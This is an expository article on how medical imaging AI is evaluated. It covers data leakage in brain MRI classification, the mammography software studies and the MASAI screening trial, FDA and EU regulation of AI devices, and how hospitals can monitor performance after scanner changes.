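Suppose a study has brain MRI scans from 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and cuts each scan into 100 slices. A two-dimensional network treats these as 20,000 separate images. If the researchers randomly assign 80% of the images to training, each person will have about 80 slices in the training set and 20 in the test set. The chance that both neighbours of a typical test slice are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of test slices will have at least one neighbour in the training set.

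Neighbouring slices of a scan look almost identical and share a diagnosis. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the network can recognise a person's skull, or the tilt of their head in the scanner, and repeat the diagnosis from the training data. Assigning all of a person's slices to the same set prevents this.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained the same networks with both kinds of split. Half the people in each dataset were healthy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the test accuracies for one of their networks, ResNet-18:

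| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 68.9% | 99.0% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68.7% | 96.9% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48.1% | 96.1% |
| Parkinson's, one Italian hospital | 34 | 51.4% | 92.6% |
| Random labels, OASIS | 200 | 50.8% | 93.7% |

The last row is the most convincing because the researchers gave each person a random diagnosis. The scans contained nothing that could predict it, but the network scored 93.7% by recognising people. The Parkinson's networks did no better than guessing on new people, yet a paper that split the data by slice could have reported them as nearly perfect. The size of the inflation depends on the network, though. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly and did poorly on new people, and better training might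 have narrowed the gap.

### Leakage in the Alzheimer's literature

In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) checked 32 studies that had trained convolutional networks on brain MRI for data leakage. They found clear leakage in six and possible leakage in ten more, whose methods were described too vaguely to be sure. One cause was splitting the data by slice. Some researchers had made altered copies of the images before dividing them, so versions of one image could end up in both the training and test sets. Others had no separate test set and may have chosen the network's settings using the same patients they tested it on.

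To see what leakage does, the group trained one network with each kind of split and tested both versions on people neither had seen:

| Balanced accuracy | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| New people, same study (ADNI) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| New people, Australian study (AIBL) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| New people, OASIS | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The two versions of the network performed about equally well on new people. Leakage had barely affected the network itself but made the validation score useless as an estimate of how well the network would work.

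Leakage can distort comparisons between deep learning and older methods. On the ADNI test set, the best convolutional network scored 0.89, while a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 0.88 using maps of grey matter computed by standard software. One study with clear leakage reported an accuracy of 0.99 for the same task. Anyone comparing that figure with the score of a properly tested older method would have credited deep learning with a large advantage it may not have had.

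In a later review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of leakage in 44 studies and found the same pattern. The average accuracy was 78.5% in the 27 low-risk studies, 91.3% in the 11 moderate-risk ones and 97.1% in the six high-risk ones. The studies used different patients and tasks, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. The share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier period included only three studies.

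Replication can provide more direct evidence. *Analysis of Features of Alzheimer's Disease*, a study of functional MRI, reported accuracies above 99%. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* (2022) describes a failed attempt to reproduce them. Accuracy was much lower when the replicators split the data by person. Splitting by slice raised the median to 84%, still well short of the original. Leakage could therefore explain part of the original result, but the replication does not prove that the original study split its data by slice.

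Some studies still split their data by slice, partly because popular public collections do not record which slices came from the same person. Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, used one such collection of 6,400 slices and reported an accuracy of 95.94%, which they call an upper bound. They found no exact duplicates, but 91% of the test slices had a similarity of at least 0.99 to some training slice, where 1 is a perfect match. They shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels for this comparison, and at that size different people's brains also look alike, so the 91% may overstate the overlap, which nobody can check without patient identifiers.

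*BrainFusionNet* (2026) reports 98.92% accuracy for a brain tumour network, also on slices without patient identifiers. The paper presents its five-fold cross-validation as a safeguard against leakage, but if the folds divide slices at random, one patient's slices can appear in both the training and held-out data in all five rounds.

### Choosing features before splitting the data

The counterpart in the older pipeline is selecting features before setting the test patients aside, which can have a large effect. Suppose a study has 50 sick and 50 healthy patients and 1,500 features that are pure noise. By chance, the 20 features that best separate the groups will differ between them by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. If the features are independent, adding them together separates the groups by 0.56 × √20 = 2.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96.

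Cross-validation will not detect this, because the features were selected using data from the patients in every held-out part. On new patients, the AUC would be 0.5. Selecting the features again within each round, using only that round's training patients, gives a valid estimate.

The inflation is usually smaller with real features, which overlap and may contain some real information. According to *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer* (2026), Demircioğlu found that selecting features too early raised the AUC by up to 0.15 across ten public radiomics datasets. The paper also estimates that 10–15% of radiomics studies that rely only on cross-validation make this mistake. Radiomics studies can also leak slices if they compute features per slice and split the slices at random.

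Readers are more likely to notice slice-level splitting, because it often produces implausibly high scores. *More slices, less truth* (2022) notes that studies with randomly chosen test images usually report accuracies above 95%, while those that split by patient report 60% to 90%. The size of the test set can be another clue. Deenadayalan's group tested on 960 of 6,400 slices, which is exactly 15%, and a split by patient would rarely give such a round figure.

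Early feature selection is harder to spot. It might raise an AUC from 0.70 to 0.85, which is good but still plausible. Often the only clue is the order of steps in the methods section. Anyone with the code and data can detect either mistake by shuffling the diagnoses between patients and rerunning the whole analysis, which should give an AUC of about 0.5 if the method is sound. But only 13 of the 61 COVID-19 papers had public code.

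### What studies of foundation models tested

Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 peer-reviewed studies of models pretrained only on images. The reviewers work at Quibim, a medical imaging company. They counted how many studies reported each kind of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Studies out of 67 |
|---|---|
| More than one task | 58 |
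| Different diseases | 54 |
| Different hospitals | 23 |
| Different types of scan, such as CT and MRI | 19 |
| Different scanners | 4 |

The count for scanners is approximate, since the review's table marks at least one more study. Even so, few developers tested for the problem that the probe studies found in nearly every set of features. At least 33 studies had data from several centres but did not report a test across them, so lack of data was not always the reason.

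The review also counts 63 studies as addressing robustness, but a study qualified by describing a single relevant design choice or test, and the reviewers did not judge its quality. Only 34 studies met the same loose standard for fairness.

Of the 49 studies that compared their model with other pretrained models, 94% reported that theirs was better on all or nearly all tasks. Bias of the kind suspected in the radiomics comparisons probably contributed to this result, though newer models may also be better than older ones. The review excluded preprints and studies that only benchmarked existing models, so it provides little evidence of how these models perform in independent tests.

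### Test patients in the pretraining data

A foundation model's pretraining data may include scans from the test hospital, or even from the test patients. Wen and colleagues described a small-scale version of this leakage. Researchers train a network to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, then fine-tune it to detect mild cognitive impairment. If some of the healthy people in the first training set are also in the second test set, the network has already been trained to classify them as healthy.

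People who fine-tune a foundation model may not know what data it was pretrained on. If its developers pretrained it on the NIH chest X-rays and a hospital group later fine-tunes and tests it on the same X-rays, the group may be testing on images used in pretraining, even if it keeps its own training and test patients strictly apart. If pretraining used the diagnoses, the model may have memorised some of them. If pretraining used only the images, the advantage in testing is probably smaller, but the model's features may still suit those images better than images from a new hospital.

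Overlap between pretraining and test images is a realistic concern, because 37 of the 67 studies used only public datasets, and researchers often use public datasets for testing too. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal which images it learned from. A list of dataset names helps, but one dataset can contain another without its users noticing, as happened with the COVID-19 collections. Comparing files will find exact copies but miss resized or compressed ones. The safest test uses scans taken after the developers finished collecting their pretraining data.

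### What the checklists ask for

Four recent checklists cover much of this. CLAIM 2024 lists what a medical imaging paper should report, and TRIPOD+AI does the same for clinical prediction models of any kind. PROBAST+AI is for judging the risk of bias, and METRICS is for scoring the quality of radiomics studies.

| Checklist | Scanners | Hospitals | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM 2024 | How the images were acquired | Sources of the data; testing on external data | How data were divided, and whether by image, patient or hospital |
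| TRIPOD+AI | No separate item; covered by how predictors were measured | Number and location of centres; any differences in performance between them | How data were used for development and evaluation |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether predictors were measured in a similar way for everyone | Whether the data sources were appropriate | Whether the analysis dealt with overfitting |
| METRICS | Scan settings; unstable features; confounders | Data from several centres; external testing | Whether the data were divided properly |

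CLAIM is the clearest about splits, and an honest response to its item on them would reveal slice-level splitting. METRICS comes closest to covering scanner shortcuts, through its item on confounders. None of the four directly requires the most useful table, a count of the sick and healthy patients scanned on each machine. Castiglioni's group reported the same kind of counts for bedside and standing X-rays. Without them, nobody could have calculated how well the type of X-ray alone predicted COVID-19.

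Researchers often leave out what checklists ask for. Even among the 37 deep learning papers that passed the COVID-19 documentation screen, 29 had no external validation and 26 did not describe the patients in each part of the data. Of the 24 papers scored on the radiomics checklist, only six reported external validation, and none used a phantom or a public scanning protocol to standardise the images. In the Alzheimer's review, 35 of 44 studies did not adjust for confounders such as age, sex or scanner, and only seven tested on independent data. Nearly all these studies predate the four checklists above, so they can't show whether the newer versions have helped.

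Complete reporting would not reveal every shortcut either. A paper on the network discussed earlier, which detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, could satisfy most of these items. If nobody had recorded which patients had a drain, an auditor could not discover the problem from the paper.

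## Trials, regulation and monitoring of products in use

An audit can show how researchers tested a model, but not whether patients do better once doctors use it. The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from breast screening, the only field where radiologists have used both feature-based software and deep networks on a large scale.

### Feature-based software in American clinics

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first program that looks for cancer on mammograms. The software marked suspicious spots, and a radiologist decided which marks to follow up. Few clinics used it until Medicare raised its payments in 2002.

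A study published in 2007 covered 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of them installed the software during that time, all choosing the same product, ImageChecker. Their results changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
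| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies are too large to be due to chance. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), because only 156 of the mammograms read after installation came from women with cancer. The researchers estimated that for each additional cancer found, clinics would recall about 157 more women and biopsy 15 of them.

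These radiologists were new to the software and mostly read film. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, addressed both problems by comparing digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change these results.

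Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%). They may have come to rely on the software's marks, since an earlier experiment had found that radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. However, half of the 107 used the software for at least 93% of their mammograms. If cancer was as common as in the rest of the study, the figure without software is based on only about 230 cases, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about it.

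In early laboratory studies, the software marked a high proportion of known cancers on selected mammograms. Lehman and colleagues explain why this didn't help in clinics. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would reveal one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has to dismiss thousands of false marks for each useful one is quite likely to dismiss the useful one too.

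Clinics chose whether to buy the software, so unrecorded differences between them could have affected both American studies. An English trial avoided this problem. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women to different ways of reading their mammograms. For about 93% of them, two radiologists read the mammogram, and one radiologist using the software read it separately. The two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, with a recall rate of 3.4%. The single radiologist with the software found 198, with a recall rate of 3.9%.

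The English result is more favorable to the software than the American ones, but it doesn't contradict them. The trial had no group in which a single radiologist read the scans without the software, so it can't show how many of the 198 cancers that radiologist would have found alone.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is a Swedish trial of Transpara, a commercial convolutional network that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI group or a control group. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

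The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

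| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, a large reduction for screening programmes that are short of radiologists.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and describes this as 12% fewer. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third lower with AI to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that condition. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it prevented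 any.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here means the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening or later, and others might never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis).

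According to the position paper, the extra cancers are a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, because treatment works best at this stage. But some small invasive cancers grow slowly, and only results from later screening rounds can show how many of the 76 mattered.

### Why a test set could not have answered this

A retrospective study can estimate how many readings a network would save. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes one based on 30,724 Norwegian examinations with breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. If radiologists read only the examinations with a high AI score, human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

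This calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining 30% as they had before. They might become more alert, knowing that every examination was high-risk, or they might tire and trust the score too much. The American studies had already shown that laboratory estimates can fail badly when people respond to software in unexpected ways. MASAI measured the decisions of radiologists who saw the scores.

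Random assignment also makes scanner differences an unlikely explanation for the results. Women in both groups attended the same screening sites during the same months, so about the same share of each group would have been imaged on each machine, unlike in the American clinics.

A randomised trial doesn't show which cues a network uses, so a shortcut that happens to work at the trial's sites could have contributed to a good result.

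### Using the Swedish result elsewhere

The women in MASAI came from four screening sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Their screening programme differs from American practice in ways that affect what the software can do. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists in the interim analysis recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. The American clinics in the 2007 study recalled 13.2% after installing their software. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so there is no second reading for the software to eliminate.

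Comparing MASAI with the American studies does not isolate the effect of learned features, because the software was also used differently. In the American clinics, it added marks for a single reader, while in the Swedish trial it was also used to select which mammograms would have two readers. Both this selection and better marks may have contributed to the Swedish gain, but the trial did not test them separately. The strongest conclusion is that one deep learning system, used in one particular way, helped radiologists find more cancers, which the older software did not do in routine American use.

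The software version also matters. MASAI used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions were about the same for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Version 2.1 is probably better, but if it also gave the highest score to more healthy women, a clinic using the MASAI rule would need more second readings. The scores alone are not enough to predict the effect on radiologists' decisions.

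MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results by January 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions others under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Their results should show how much the benefit depends on the screening programme.

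Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that in September 2026 the company Vara received European certification for software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist. In MASAI at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so its results are not evidence that reporting without one is safe.

### What FDA clearance requires

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, counts 1,614 entries in the September 4, 2026 update. About three-quarters are in radiology. The list has 42 entries from before 2016 and 335 from 2025.

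The oldest radiology entry on the FDA's list is ImageChecker, the program from the 2007 mammography study, so a place on the list doesn't mean that a product uses deep learning or helps patients. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

Nearly all of these products reached the market through the 510(k) process. A company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same purpose and raises no new kinds of safety question. The company usually doesn't need to run a trial. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis of the 691 devices on the list in October 2023, which found that 96.7% had used this route and only 0.4% had gone through premarket approval, the stricter process for high-risk devices.

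Few products have evidence like MASAI's. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and publications for every AI device cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because trial registrations don't always name the product, but they would have to be many times higher for such evidence to be common.

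Hospitals also learn little about where a company tested its product. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices, and 93 did not report testing at more than one site. The companies may have tested at more sites, since the FDA warns that its summaries leave out most of what applicants submit. But a hospital can't check whether the tests included its own make of scanner if the summary doesn't list the scanners.

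### What recalls can reveal

Companies had recalled 5.8% of the same 691 devices, or about 40, according to a review also cited by IntuitionLabs. Most of the recalls were for software defects. The share eventually recalled will probably be higher, because many of the devices had been on the market for less than a year.

A low rate of product recalls is weak evidence that networks keep working on new scanners, because somebody has to notice a fault before a recall starts. People notice when a program crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient. If a network starts missing a few more cancers after a scanner upgrade, it still returns a normal-looking score for every patient. The missed cancers may not appear for years, and even then doctors have no particular reason to suspect the scanner.

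### Test data and planned updates in the US

A draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI product. It recommends that companies test on data that is separate from the training data and represents the patients and conditions the product is meant for. IntuitionLabs still described the guidance as a draft in October 2026, and even final FDA guidance is not binding.

The rules for updates are further along. Companies normally need a new FDA review for a significant change to a product, which discourages them from retraining a network even when they have better data. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. The plan sets out:

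- which changes the company intends to make
- how it will make and test them
- how it will assess their effect on benefits and risks

Suppose a company sells a network for CT scans from two manufacturers and wants to add a third. Its plan could specify how many scans it will collect from the new machines, which patients' scans it will exclude from training, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity on each machine. If the retrained network passes, the company can release it without another application. According to one analysis, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

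Such a plan is a sensible way to deal with the problem that every retrained network is a new model, but it covers only changes the company makes to its own product. When a hospital replaces a scanner or installs new image-processing software, the network's input changes even though the network has not, and the company may not know about it.

Newer kinds of model are harder to review. Testing a foundation model on one disease gives little evidence of how well it performs other tasks. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate devices based on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards. There is also pressure to reduce review before sale. AuntMinnie reported in March 2026 that the American College of Radiology had sent the FDA its requests concerning a petition to exempt AI devices from 510(k) review. If regulators check products less before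 sale, detecting problems will depend more on the hospitals that use them.

### The European rules

In the EU, imaging software comes under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is generally in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. A company can't certify such a product itself and needs an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The company must also keep collecting data on safety and performance after sale.

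The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including medical devices that a notified body must assess. Two of the requirements are directly relevant to scanner problems. Training and test data must take account of the setting where the system will be used, and providers must monitor how it performs there. As with the American change plans, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them in the original one.

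The original text applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed leaving more of the detail to the device regulation. Companies and hospitals would therefore be wise to check the current text before planning around the 2027 date.

European hospitals have less public information about AI devices than American ones. MyBusinessFuture reports that the EU has no public list of certified AI devices and estimates that at least 219 were on the market in January 2025. Parts of the EU's device database became mandatory in May 2026, but a complete overview is several years away.

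### How a scanner upgrade can change the results

Neither system of rules prevents a hospital from upgrading its scanners. A simple calculation shows what an upgrade could do. Suppose a network's scores average 0 in healthy patients and 2 in patients with cancer, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The hospital flags every score above 1.645, a threshold that 5% of healthy patients exceed. It scans 1,000 people a week, ten of whom have cancer.

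The table compares two possible effects of new image-processing software. In one, every score drops by 0.5. In the other, the software smooths away fine detail that the network needs, so the average score in patients with cancer drops from 2 to 1 while healthy patients' scores stay the same.

| | Healthy patients flagged | Cancers flagged | Flags per week | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 5.0% | 64% | 56 | 0.92 |
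| Every score lower by 0.5 | 1.6% | 44% | 20 | 0.92 |
| Weaker signal from cancers | 5.0% | 26% | 52 | 0.76 |

If every score drops by 0.5, the clinic should notice in the first week, because the number of flags would fall from 56 to 20 and it usually varies by about 7 from week to week. The AUC would not change. The clinic can fix the problem by lowering the threshold by 0.5.

The weaker signal is more dangerous. The network now misses about twice as many cancers, but weekly flags fall only from 56 to 52, which looks like normal variation. Changing the threshold cannot fix this.

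### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

The surest way to measure missed cancers is to wait for them to appear. MASAI followed women for two years after screening, and its final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. A hospital can't wait that long to find out whether last month's upgrade was safe, but some information arrives sooner:

| When | What a hospital can track | What it can miss |
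|---|---|---|
| Same day | Image quality; scores and flags on each scanner | A weaker signal from disease |
| Weeks | Biopsy results in flagged patients; disagreements between the network and radiologists | Disease that both the network and the radiologists missed |
| One to two years | Cancers diagnosed after a normal result | The effects of more recent changes |

Biopsy results would reveal the weaker signal in the example. Before the upgrade, about 6.4 of the 56 patients flagged each week have cancer, compared with 2.6 of 52 afterwards. Over four weeks, the expected number of confirmed cancers falls from about 26 to 10, which is hard to attribute to chance. A hospital that scans 100 people a week would need most of a year to collect the same evidence, and a change in its patient mix could produce a similar drop.

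It is better to test for such effects before the upgrade goes live. Staff can scan a phantom with the old and new settings, although this won't show whether real tumours have become harder to detect. Some scanners store the raw data, which lets staff process the same patients' scans with both settings and compare the network's scores.

To check an update to the network, the hospital can keep a fixed set of past images with known diagnoses and run each new version on them, as the comparison of Transpara versions did. This set can't show the effect of a scanner upgrade, because all its images come from the old scanner.

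### What automated image checks catch

Software can also check each image before the network processes it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of such checks called AutoQC. The team developed and tested it on X-rays from 21,862 patients, one image per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. The software corrects rotated images, crops borders, removes printed text and sets aside images that are unsuitable or of poor quality.

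The software removed all text, which models often use as a shortcut, from 88.5% of the X-rays, and another 8.9% had no text to begin with. In about 0.5%, or one in 200, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lung. Even at that rate, a clinic would not want software to alter images of the lungs without flagging the change.

The team also trained networks to recognise whether an X-ray was a frontal view, using images with and without their text. The network trained on the original images did significantly worse when the text was removed, so it had been relying partly on that text. The network trained without text did well either way.

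The quality check was much less reliable. It caught only 34% of poor images, although it rarely rejected good ones (specificity 96.7%). Most of the poor images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one of the outside collections. When the team excluded images with these faults, sensitivity rose to 100%. That 100% applies to faults the software can recognise, such as blur, low contrast and wide empty borders. Images from a new hospital may have other faults, so domain shift can affect the checking software as well as a diagnostic network.

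Hospitals can't rely on the information stored with each image. Selby and colleagues looked for the direction of the X-ray in a standard description field and found it in only 56.5% of files. Where it was present, relying on it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of cases. A monitoring system that sorts scores by scanner or type of image needs to check these fields first, or it may misgroup images and hide the change it is meant to detect.

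AutoQC is designed to clean up image collections before training, and the team has not yet tested it as a live monitor. It took about 17 seconds per image on a machine with 100 processors, which is fast enough for most X-ray departments but needs more computing power than many have. Its checks are also limited to faults that a person could see. Images smoothed as in the worked example might pass all of them, because they would not look wrong and radiologists often prefer smoother images.
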